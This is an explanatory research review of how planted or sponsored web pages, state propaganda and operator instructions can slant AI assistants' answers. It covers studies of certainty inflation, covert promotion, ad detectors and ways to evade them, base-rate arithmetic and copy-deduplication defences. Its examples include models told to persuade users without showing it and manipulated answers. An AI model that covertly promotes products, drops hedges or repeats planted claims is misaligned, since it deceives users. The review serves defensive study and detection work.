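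People often use "LLM grooming" both for getting text into training data and for getting it into a chatbot's search results, which confuses the debate. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the Pravda articles as entering the training data of major chatbots, but NewsGuard's audit counted claims that chatbots repeated, and a chatbot can repeat a claim it has just found in a search. The reply by Alyukov and colleagues is mainly about references to websites, so it provides little evidence about training. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help separate the two routes.

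TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their data before training, and believe they were the first to do so. They cite an official Latvian list of web domains linked to Russian state-controlled media, and they filtered Russian-language pages by topic. A list of domains probably wouldn't be enough on its own, since 88% of the matching documents in the Chinese case were on sites that such a list would probably miss. Filtering by topic catches more of the copies, but it presumably also discards honest Russian writing on the same subjects, which was already scarce.

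## Does a slanted source change the answer and the reader's opinion?

A slanted source can change an assistant's answer, and slanted but accurate text can shift a reader's opinion a little. But no published study seems to have tested whether a slanted page changes readers' views through an assistant's answer. The evidence comes from experiments that each test one step, and in most of the experiments on readers, the slant came from the assistant's operator or the model itself, not from a page it had retrieved.

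### Citing a page and absorbing it

An assistant can attach a link to the Velmar entry to a sentence it would have written anyway. It can also take over the entry's 97% figure, its comparison with boiling, and the order in which it presents them. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, call the choice of a source "selection" and its contribution of wording, facts or structure "absorption". They analysed 21,143 citations that ChatGPT, Google's AI answers and Perplexity gave in response to 602 prompts, and scored the pages they could download:

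influence = 0.20 × min(number of citations / 3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − position of first citation) + 0.20 × share of paragraphs covered + 0.25 × word similarity + 0.20 × phrase overlap

Position runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end. Phrase overlap is based on shared sequences of two and three words.

ChatGPT cited 6.9 sources per prompt, with an average influence of 0.27 per page, while Perplexity cited 16.4, with an average of 0.06. Encyclopedia pages had the highest average of any type of site (0.21), compared with 0.10 for commercial pages and 0.07 for news. These categories describe the site rather than its prose, so the averages don't show whether writing like an encyclopedia makes a page more influential. The averages also pool three platforms whose typical scores differ more than fourfold, so a type of site that ChatGPT cites often would score well for that reason alone.

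The formula's bigger problem is that 55% of the weight depends on where the links are. Suppose an answer has one paragraph and cites a page once, at the very start. The page scores 0.067 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.417, well above ChatGPT's average, even if the answer shares no words with it. When an answer has 16 citations, each page also tends to cover fewer paragraphs, which probably explains part of the gap between Perplexity and ChatGPT.

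The rest of the score measures text similarity, which doesn't prove influence either. A page and an answer may both repeat the same press release. The model may have learned the facts in training, which is especially likely for anything on Wikipedia. Search engines also pick pages that resemble the question, and the answer will resemble the question too. A page can also influence an answer in ways that measures of shared wording miss. If the Velmar entry leads a model to leave out the nitrate result, there is no text to compare. Zhang and colleagues accept that their score is only a proxy and make no causal claims.

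To measure influence properly, researchers have to compare answers with and without the source. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as this kind of difference:

influence = P(product recommended, with the intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

FORGE, the benchmark with invented brands, comes close to measuring this because it compared answers based on altered pages with answers based on the originals.

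### From "may" to "is"

Models often make a claim sound more certain when they restate it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which the level of certainty changed in either direction:

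| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist mentioned chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the cause. When rewriting findings as news, Claude and Gemini tended to open with phrases like "Scientists have" and use verbs like "discovered", which make it hard to include a qualifier like "may".

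Repeated rewriting makes this worse. Claude raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The later rounds had less effect than the first, since changing a fifth of the remaining sentences each time would have brought the total to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). This could matter on the web, where the page an assistant retrieves may already be a model's summary of another page. Instructions to the models reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

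These rates are approximate because people disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Agreement among the 129 people who checked a sample was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini still matched their consensus better than the average individual did. The test also used single sentences, while an assistant answering a question has to compress several pages.

Models also differ in how often they attribute a claim to its source. *Generics in science communication* asked people and models how to report a statistically significant finding. Among people, 64% preferred wording such as "study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time, while DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, choosing "study suggests" 56% of the time.

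Summaries can also change the framing. According to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), models altered the sentiment or framing of a text in 26% of summaries and gave too much weight to its beginning in 10%. That extra weight would help a page that opens with its best figure. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared 27 summarization models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing than summaries by people, with higher rates in science and public health.

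None of this shows that a slanted source leads to a more slanted answer. A model could tone down an excited advertisement and remove the hedges from an honest review, making the two harder to tell apart.

### How "the manufacturer says" disappears

Suppose an honest shop describes the Velmar like this: "The manufacturer says the jug can remove up to 97% of lead, based on a test it commissioned." An AI-written buying guide shortens this to "In testing, the jug removed up to 97% of lead." An assistant finds the guide and tells a user that the Velmar removes 97% of lead.

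The number stayed the same, so a check of the figure would find nothing wrong. But the guide left out the manufacturer's part in the test, and the assistant left out the test itself and the words "up to". The user now reads much the same claim that the planted reference entry makes, although the first page disclosed everything. Following the citation wouldn't reveal the manufacturer's part, because the citation leads to the guide.

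So an auditor who finds such a sentence in an answer can't assume that someone planted it. They would have to trace the claim back through each page, or remove a suspected source and ask the question again.

### Can accurate text change opinions?

Readers' opinions can shift even when everything they read is true. Tohidi, Haider and Watts tested this in *Rethinking news framing with large language models* (2025), using model-written articles that were equally accurate but differed in emphasis. Qiu and Mei report that the articles significantly changed readers' policy attitudes and emotional responses.

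*Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024), an earlier pilot, illustrates the method with articles about the US Federal Reserve's announcement of higher interest rates in March 2023. To vary the selection of facts, the researchers gave GPT either 16 positive facts or 16 negative ones from real coverage. To vary the framing, they supplied positive or negative quotes and opinions and asked for a matching tone. Reading a single article changed people's perceptions, and negative articles had more effect than positive ones.

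In the selection part of the pilot, all the facts came from real coverage, but the two groups of readers learned different ones. Similarly, readers of the Velmar entry learn about lead but not about nitrate. It is therefore only partly right to describe this kind of result, as people often do, as a change of opinion "while the facts stay the same".

Lying may not be much more persuasive than selecting facts. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi et al., 2025) compared articles containing selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. Lies had a large effect on opinions, but no larger than that of true statements selected from mainstream news. A sponsor who sticks to the truth therefore loses little persuasive power and is much harder to catch.

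An experiment with 1,912 Americans gives a better idea of the size of such effects. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had people read factually accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. They then asked for opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored them from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

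| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of opinions. An effect size of 0.14 would move a reader from the middle of the Wikipedia group to about its 56th percentile. The shift is small, but in the default version nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade readers. The experiment covered only two events. Participants gave their opinions right after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the shift lasts.

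A calm tone may help a text persuade people. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 4,829 participants in total. Messages written by models changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax about as much as messages written by ordinary people did. The models' messages were more persuasive when readers thought the author had used facts, evidence and "a dispassionate voice". This is only a correlation, and people may describe a message as factual because it has already convinced them.

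In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A slant that readers don't notice wouldn't trigger this resistance.

### Do users notice promotion that the operator inserts?

Most users don't notice the slant. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers acted as the assistant's operator and promoted certain products, so it doesn't directly cover planted pages.

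In the largest study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
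|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The scores were low mainly because people didn't notice any bias. Only 22.3% of those given a persuasive model without labels reported bias, but those who did mostly named the right books. With labels and a warning, persuasion succeeded 5.7 percentage points less often, though this difference could be due to chance.

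Hiding the intent made the model less persuasive, so an operator who wants to go unnoticed loses some influence, but the model still did far better than search placement. Of these conditions, the chat with neutral descriptions is the closest to a neutral reference text, and its small advantage over search could be chance. But this condition only tested whether putting a book first helps, because it used the books' original descriptions, which nobody had slanted for the experiment.

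Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and persuasion made no clear difference to how many did. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most people still kept their book.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use chatbots with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated answers with unlabelled ads higher, but found the practice manipulative once they knew about it. Qiu and Mei report that 49% of participants failed to detect the ads. This figure isn't comparable with the detection scores above because the studies measured different things.

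Some signs of manipulation are easier to spot than others. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral answers to the same requests. Participants readily objected to apparent commercial agendas and an overconfident tone, but often accepted flattery and wordiness as normal chatbot behaviour. Ordinary users have a harder task because they never see the neutral answer for comparison.

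### Citations and trust

Few people check the citations in an answer to find out where its claims come from. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did.

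Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. They may have read the sources even less often, since they could see a source's web address by holding the mouse over its citation number. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers searched Google for matching pages to cite, so the citations did not affect what the answers said. Some participants instead saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with matching links, but more than answers with no links. A link to a planted page could therefore make an answer more convincing to people who never open the link.

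People judge answers better when someone explains the sources to them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one of which was objectively better. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before reading any explanation, and in 165 after reading accurate explanations of where the answers came from, which claims had support, or what was missing. They still often preferred the worse answer if it was clearer or more practical. Only 21 people took part, and six of them completed 60% of the tasks, so the figures depend heavily on a few workers.

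### Has anyone measured the whole path?

No study seems to have tested whether a slanted source changes a reader's opinion through an AI's answer. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* comes closest. People who read a model's positively framed summary of a product review were 32% more likely to buy the product than people who read the original. However, the slant came from the model's summary, not from the review.

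Promotion that a model picks up from a source could be weaker than promotion by the operator, because a planted page only supplies material, while a model instructed to sell can adapt its arguments to each user throughout a conversation. But promotion from a source could also be harder to notice, because the model has no sales goal that might show in its tone, and the operator can't label a sponsor it doesn't know about. The experiments on operators can't show which difference matters more.

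Multiplying results from separate studies gives only a rough idea of the total effect. Suppose an assistant retrieves a slanted page for 10% of the people who ask about a subject and repeats the slant in 40% of those answers, and each slanted answer shifts the reader's opinion by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The average shift among everyone who asked is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.004 points, although the opinions of the 4% who received a slanted answer shift by 0.1 points.

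This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. On an obscure subject, the assistant is more likely to find the planted page, it has fewer other sources to weigh against that page, and the reader is less likely to know better. The effect on such subjects could then be much larger than the average.

Researchers could test this directly by having an assistant answer the same questions with and without a slanted page in its search results, then randomly assigning people to read one version. They would measure people's opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and some weeks later. A third group could read the slanted page itself, to show whether the assistant makes the slant more or less persuasive.

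## Can disguised sponsorship be detected?

Detectors can find some disguised sponsorship, but a detector that works on one kind of text often fails on another. In tests, the best ones find almost every advertisement that language models insert into AI search engines' answers. Detectors do much worse on sponsored social media posts that people have disguised as ordinary ones, and older models did only slightly better than guessing when they had to apply Wikipedia's neutrality rules. No detector can fully solve the problem from the text alone, because a paid paragraph and an unpaid one can be identical.

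### Ads inserted into an answer

*Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports on a round of Touché, a research competition in which teams work on the same data. The round was about ads in the answers of AI search engines. Researchers had no public collection of real ads of this kind, so the organizers had language models insert ads into answers. In one example, someone asks about a Spider-Man video game, and the altered answer also praises the PlayStation 5's graphics.

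Teams could train their detectors on about 17,000 answers from an earlier collection, roughly a third of them with ads. They then classified 6,748 new answers, of which 2,055 contained an ad. The score, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really contain an ad, with recall, the share of ads that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
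|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP (winner) | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| Git Gud | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 |
| TeamCMU | 0.945 | 0.479 | 0.636 |
| Organizers' baseline, MiniLM | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.580 |
| Pirate Passau | 0.399 | 0.917 | 0.556 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.305 | 1.000 | 0.467 |

The winning detector missed about a quarter of the ads, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged contained no ad. The next two detectors were almost always right when they flagged an answer, but they missed more than half of the ads.

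The low scores are probably due more to the training data than to the ads. MiniLM, a small language model, found 48% of the ads after the organizers trained it on the earlier collection. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the newer collection, and it found 94% of the ads in a very similar test.

Touché also had teams write ads meant to evade a detector. The most successful team got 28% of its ads past the organizers' detector, compared with 0.4% for a crude baseline that added a sentence to the end of the answer.

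### When the advertising style changes

Advertisers won't keep writing ads like those a detector was trained on. To test how detectors handle changed ads, Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on the newer collection, then had language models write new ads for the same products in the same answers. The new ads were either overt or covert, and either emotional or rational. A covert, rational ad might mention a product as one option among several and give a factual reason to choose it. This style is the closest of the four to the Velmar entry.

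The table shows the percentage of ads that each detector found. Newer models such as GPT-5 mini wrote the ads in the last two columns.

| Detector | Familiar ads | Overt, emotional | Covert, rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word by word | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| BERT, word by word | 98.3 | 99.1 | 90.5 |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7 | 99.2 | 80.8 |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6 | 94.9 | 59.2 |
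| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8 | 93.2 | 62.7 |
| Random forest | 91.4 | 71.1 | 43.0 |
| Support vector machine | 81.2 | 72.4 | 50.8 |

The word-by-word detectors use the whole answer as context to label each word as part of an ad or not. The sentence-pair detectors check whether one sentence follows from another as it would in an answer without ads. The last two are older, simpler methods that look at the words of one sentence at a time. They are the ones that would run easily on a phone, but they did worst.

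Covert ads were significantly harder to detect than overt ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and rational ads were significantly harder to detect than emotional ones in 20 of 28. This is good evidence that a restrained, factual style helps promotion get past a filter, even if it does little to increase a model's trust in the text. But the best detector performed almost as well on the harder ads, so the advantage may shrink as filters improve.

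All the ads in this experiment were added to finished answers, so a detector may be picking up on where a sentence about a product interrupts the surrounding text. An assistant that relies on the Velmar entry would write the whole answer from slanted facts, without any such interruption. Heineking and colleagues want to test ads that influence an answer while the model is writing it, which would be closer to this case.

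An ad blocker also has to locate where the ad begins and ends. In Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, teams also had to mark the exact text of an ad and rewrite the answer without it. Heineking and colleagues had found that marking an ad's text is harder than flagging that an answer contains one. When the best detector had to mark the product, the advertiser and the rest of the ad exactly, its F1 was 0.80 on familiar ads and 0.69 on covert, rational ads written by newer models.

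### Ads that people disguise as ordinary posts

The *CHASM* dataset contains 4,992 posts collected from the Chinese platform RedNote in September and October 2024. It excludes posts with an advertising label. Annotators classed 612 of the posts (12.3%) as covert advertisements. Another 1,127 mentioned products but, in the annotators' view, didn't advertise them.

The annotators looked for three kinds of evidence:

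- information that helps people buy, such as a shopping link or an invitation to a private chat, which sometimes appears only in an image or a comment
- exaggerated claims and sales talk
- a focus on one product or brand, whereas ordinary users often compare several and mention faults

Three annotators voted on each post that involved a product. They often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. On test questions with agreed answers, voting raised accuracy from 78% to 94%.

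Of the 15 models that worked from instructions alone, GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.597. It found 84% of the covert ads, but more than half of the posts it flagged were not covert ads. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92%, but only 27% of the posts it flagged were covert ads. Training on the dataset helped much more than better instructions did, raising the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 0.421 to 0.756. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better without training.

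Even the trained model relied on more than the post's text, and it did worse when the researchers removed the images or the comments. In a sample of 34 errors, 12 involved clues in the comments that it had missed. An assistant that extracts only the main text of a page wouldn't receive those clues.

The labels have a more basic weakness: the annotators didn't know who had been paid. They inferred it from the posts, so a high score means that a model agrees with the annotators. They also treated sales talk and shopping links as evidence of payment. They would probably have labeled a paid post with neither as innocent, and a detector that correctly flagged it would have lost points. *CHASM* therefore tests whether models can find the less carefully disguised ads.

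Other research suggests that models struggle when the clues are faint. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) describes a study by Gui and colleagues in which language models judged whether posts were advertising and justified their answers under advertising law. The models did markedly worse on ambiguous posts.

### Promotional wording in encyclopedias

Researchers have also built detectors for puffery, the promotional wording that Wikipedia's neutrality policy forbids. In *More Than Words* (2021), people read short excerpts from Wikipedia articles and judged whether the articles had a promotional tone. The passages that had most influenced a detector were sometimes highlighted.

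Wikipedia now has a tool called Tone Check, which uses a small language model to look for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording in new text before an editor publishes it, according to its page *Edit check/Tone Check*. The tool works in 17 languages, according to *AI/ML Request*, a page on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker.

Tone Check may well improve articles, but a paid editor who gets the prompt can remove the superlatives. Promotional wording is also poor evidence of payment. Wikipedia editors reported in *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) that text from language models often sounds promotional, so a volunteer who drafts an article with a chatbot could trigger the same prompt.

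General-purpose models can read the whole policy, so they may be better suited to the job. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium. Each model classified edits as neutral or biased. Half were edits that Wikipedia editors had corrected for bias, and half were the corrected versions.

The models were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best combination of model and instructions reached about 64%. Including Wikipedia's policy or examples in the prompt did not significantly change accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many edits biased (83% when given no examples), while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral.

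People find this hard too. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people identified the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time. Some of the labels may also be misleading. *TSM-Bench* (2026) found that selecting Wikipedia edits by their stated neutrality reasons also picks up corrections of political or historical facts. The version before such a correction has no wording that marks it as biased. Ashkinaze and colleagues used data selected in a similar way.

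GPT-4 was much better at removing bias than the models were at recognizing it. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, and crowd workers rated 70% of the rewrites more neutral than the editors' versions. The two tasks don't share a scale, but the combination is worrying because a sponsor only needs the rewriting to work, while a filter has to recognize the bias.

These models are old, and newer ones at least seem to be consistent. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, language models rated the neutrality of encyclopedia articles on a five-point scale. When the researchers reworded the instructions and the definition of neutrality, 86% of the ratings did not change. This consistency doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

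Even a perfect puffery detector would pass the Velmar entry, because the entry's slant comes from what it leaves out. To detect the omissions, a system would have to look up other sources about the product.

### Manipulation in a model's own answers

An assistant's operator can also slant its answers directly, without a planted page. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether other models can detect this. They defined ten types of "hidden intentions", including covert commercial promotion and political slant, and had two small models answer 4,000 prompts. Half of the answers contained a manipulation.

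Simple classifiers' F1 fell below 0.15 for several types of manipulation on topics they hadn't seen in training. They also often flagged innocent answers that merely shared some vocabulary with manipulative ones.

Large language models did better as judges, especially when they were told what to look for. In the table, "informed" judges received a description of the type of manipulation, while "uninformed" judges were told only that there might be some.

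| Judge | Informed: missed | Informed: false alarms | Uninformed: missed | Uninformed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean answers that the judge flagged. When uninformed, o3 missed half of the manipulations and Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the clean answers. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 when uninformed but missed more manipulations.

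Some detections counted as false alarms may have been correct, since an answer could contain a manipulation other than the one the researchers added. But the test was easy in other ways, because each manipulation was overt and appeared in a single answer. A careful operator could spread a slight slant across a long conversation.

### The base-rate problem

Half of the answers in that test were manipulated. Covert advertising is presumably much rarer on the real web, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false there.

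Suppose 50 of 1,000 pages are covert ads, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 45 covert ads and about 48 honest pages (5% of 950), so only about half of the flagged pages are covert ads. If only 10 of the 1,000 pages were covert ads, it would flag 9 of them and about 50 honest pages, and 15% of the flagged pages would be covert ads.

Srivastav and colleagues use the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of pages or answers that really are covert advertising or manipulation:

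precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

An uninformed GPT-5.4 judge finds 73% of manipulated answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all answers are manipulated, about 88% of its flags are correct. With the same error rates, that share falls to 28% if 5% of answers are manipulated, and to 7% if 1% are.

The same arithmetic applies to the trained *CHASM* model. It found 73% of the covert ads, and its precision of 78% implies that it flagged roughly 3% of the other posts. If 1% of posts were covert ads instead of 12%, only about one in five of the posts it flagged would be covert ads. Nobody knows the true prevalence on the web, so the model's precision in practice is also unknown.

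Whether a precision of 50% is good enough depends on how the flagged pages are used. If a moderator reviews each one, checking 93 pages to find 45 covert ads is far better than reading all 1,000. If a search engine removes flagged pages automatically, it penalizes about as many honest publishers as dishonest ones. For 90% of the flagged pages in the first example to be covert ads, a detector that still caught 45 ads could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 honest pages, or about 0.5%.

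A second detector would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it had the same error rates and checked the 93 flagged pages, it would keep about 40 of the covert ads and only 2 or 3 of the honest pages, so about 94% of its alarms would be right.

Detectors that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. Heineking and colleagues compared two detectors, MiniLM and MPNet, and found that both missed 45% of the ads that at least one of them missed. A second check is more likely to catch ads the first one missed if it uses different evidence.

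### Two identical paragraphs

Suppose 100 people publish the same paragraph about the Velmar, and its manufacturer paid five of them. A detector that reads only the text receives the same input 100 times. If it flags all 100, only 5% of its flags are correct. If it flags none, it misses all five paid writers. If it flags some at random, still only 5% of its flags are correct on average. More training or a more capable model wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show who was paid.

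Most paid texts differ from unpaid ones, and the detectors above work as well as they do because many sponsors leave traces in the wording. Catching careless sponsors is worthwhile, but a sponsor can rewrite a text until the traces are gone, and the text is still paid for.

Evidence from outside the text can separate the five paid paragraphs from the rest. It is easiest to see how much in terms of odds:

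odds after the evidence = odds before × (how common the evidence is among paid texts / how common it is among unpaid texts)

The odds that any one paragraph is paid start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The wording is the same in every case, so it doesn't change the odds. Suppose one paragraph belongs to a burst of posts from connected accounts, and such bursts are 20 times as common among paid texts as among unpaid ones. The odds rise to 20 to 19, a chance of about 51%. If the page also has a link that earns its author a commission, and such links are 10 times as common among paid texts, the odds rise to 200 to 19, or about 91%. Two moderately strong clues can therefore make it likely that a paragraph is paid, provided that the clues are independent. The ratios of 20 and 10 are invented, and a real investigator would have to estimate them.

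### Evidence of payment, authorship, timing and coordination

Each kind of outside evidence can also have an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | a link that earns the author a commission | an honest reviewer who also earns commission |
| Authorship | an account that only writes about one firm's clients | a specialist or a fan |
| Timing | many posts about one product within half an hour | a product launch |
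| Coordination | unrelated articles that cite the same obscure websites | a subject with few sources |

Investigators have already used most of these. Shared references helped expose Wiki-PR on Wikipedia. The text matching that Waight and colleagues used on Chinese state scripts works even when the copied text appears on a page that looks independent. The provider that Liu and colleagues paid published all its posts within half an hour, which left an obvious timing pattern, although a more patient provider could have spread them over a month.

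Commission links identify a financial interest whatever the text sounds like. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* cites a 2018 study by Mathur and colleagues, which found that only about 10% of YouTube and Pinterest content with such commercial ties disclosed them. It also cites a method by Kim and colleagues (2021) that ranks posts by how likely they are to be undisclosed sponsorship, using the relations between influencers and brands as well as text and images. Another study it describes, by Zarei and colleagues, estimated that 17.7% of influencers' posts without a sponsorship declaration were sponsored. That estimate applies to the influencers they studied, not to web pages in general.

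Viewers can also supply evidence of sponsorship. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) started from segments of YouTube videos that people had reported as sponsored in SponsorBlock, a crowd-sourced database. Children and teenagers were likely to see the 3,360 videos. YouTube's own "Includes paid promotion" label was missing from 45.5% of them, so a detector that relied on the label would have missed nearly half.

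For each video, Bertaglia and colleagues give detectors four levels of evidence, from the transcript alone up to the sales page linked in the description, so researchers can compare the benefit of extra evidence with the effort of collecting it. However, the detectors' task is to identify what a segment promotes and which legal risks it raises, not whether anyone paid for it. GPT-5.4 also supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model.

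*CHASM* recommends that platforms use three kinds of data that could not be collected for the study. The first is the author's history, since a sudden change of topic or style may be a sign of a paid post. The second is how users react, including how often they report a post. The third is how a post changes over time, since an author can turn an innocent-looking post into an advertisement days later by adding a shopping link in the comments. A detector that checks the post only on publication would miss this.

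Platforms, advertising networks and sponsors hold most of this evidence. An assistant that retrieves the Velmar entry sees one page at one moment. It could compare the page with others, but it normally can't see the author's account history or a bank transfer.

Political persuasion is even harder to detect, because there may be no product, link or sale to trace. The communication researcher Irina Lock explains in the abstract of a keynote at the 2026 Touché meeting that much lobbying happens in private and that lobbyists may have good reasons to express their positions indirectly. A think tank could therefore repeat a client's argument in a report without naming the client or leaving any public record of the payment.

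## What can assistants, platforms and regulators do?

Assistants can reduce the influence of planted pages by counting copies of one text as a single source, and in tests this prevents most false claims from spreading through copied news. They can also tell users where a claim comes from. Neither step does much against a sponsor that publishes one original page and hides its interest. Advertising law forbids many such pages, but it applies mainly to the sponsor and those it pays. It probably doesn't apply to a company whose assistant repeats the page in good faith.

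### Counting copies once

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models claims about invented people, so the models had little to rely on except the news reports provided. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a larger model, the share rose from 21% to 90%.

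Telling the models that the reports were copied helped only some of them. When the prompt said that all three reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of the false claims to accepting none, but phi4 still accepted 82% and Llama 74%. The models also had no way to tell true claims about invented people from false ones, and accepted both at nearly the same rates. Telling Gemini about the reprints therefore made it reject almost all the true claims too.

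The researchers got better results by removing the copies before the model read anything. Their software splits the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and compares articles from different outlets:

overlap = sequences in both articles / sequences in either article

If the overlap is at least 0.6, the software links the two articles. It then shows the model only one report from each linked group. A second check, which compares the names in two reports, looks for copies in new wording. Metales and colleagues tested the combination by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles:

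| How the false claim spread | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three ways below, no defence | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| Identical copies, with the defence | 9% | 7% |
| Reworded copies, with the defence | 14% | 9% |
| Reworded copies with invented details, with the defence | 34% | 25% |

The defence also made phi4 accept 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 10 points fewer.

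The check on names is necessary because the overlap measure linked none of the articles that three language models had reworded. It works because a rewrite rarely contains new names, whereas a reporter working independently usually finds new people to quote. The check separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it detected only 17% of the real articles that drew on a shared source in less obvious ways. Adding invented names and details makes the check fail more often, as the last row of the table suggests.

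Counting a set of copies as one article is fairer to honest publishers than deleting the copies. In a sample of 200,000 real articles, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, and most of the copying was innocent. Of 123 genuine copies that the researchers classified, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and only 8 were press releases.

Sponsors can also avoid copying. Suppose five websites each write their own article about the Velmar water jug, and all take the 97% figure from the manufacturer's test. A copy detector would count five sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a stricter standard based on where the evidence came from, regardless of how many outlets carry it. The five articles are one source by that standard, and the consumer group that ranked the jug sixth is another.

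*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several papers from one clinical trial, even when they could recognize that the papers were related. Developers may therefore need software that combines the evidence, instead of leaving the model to do it.

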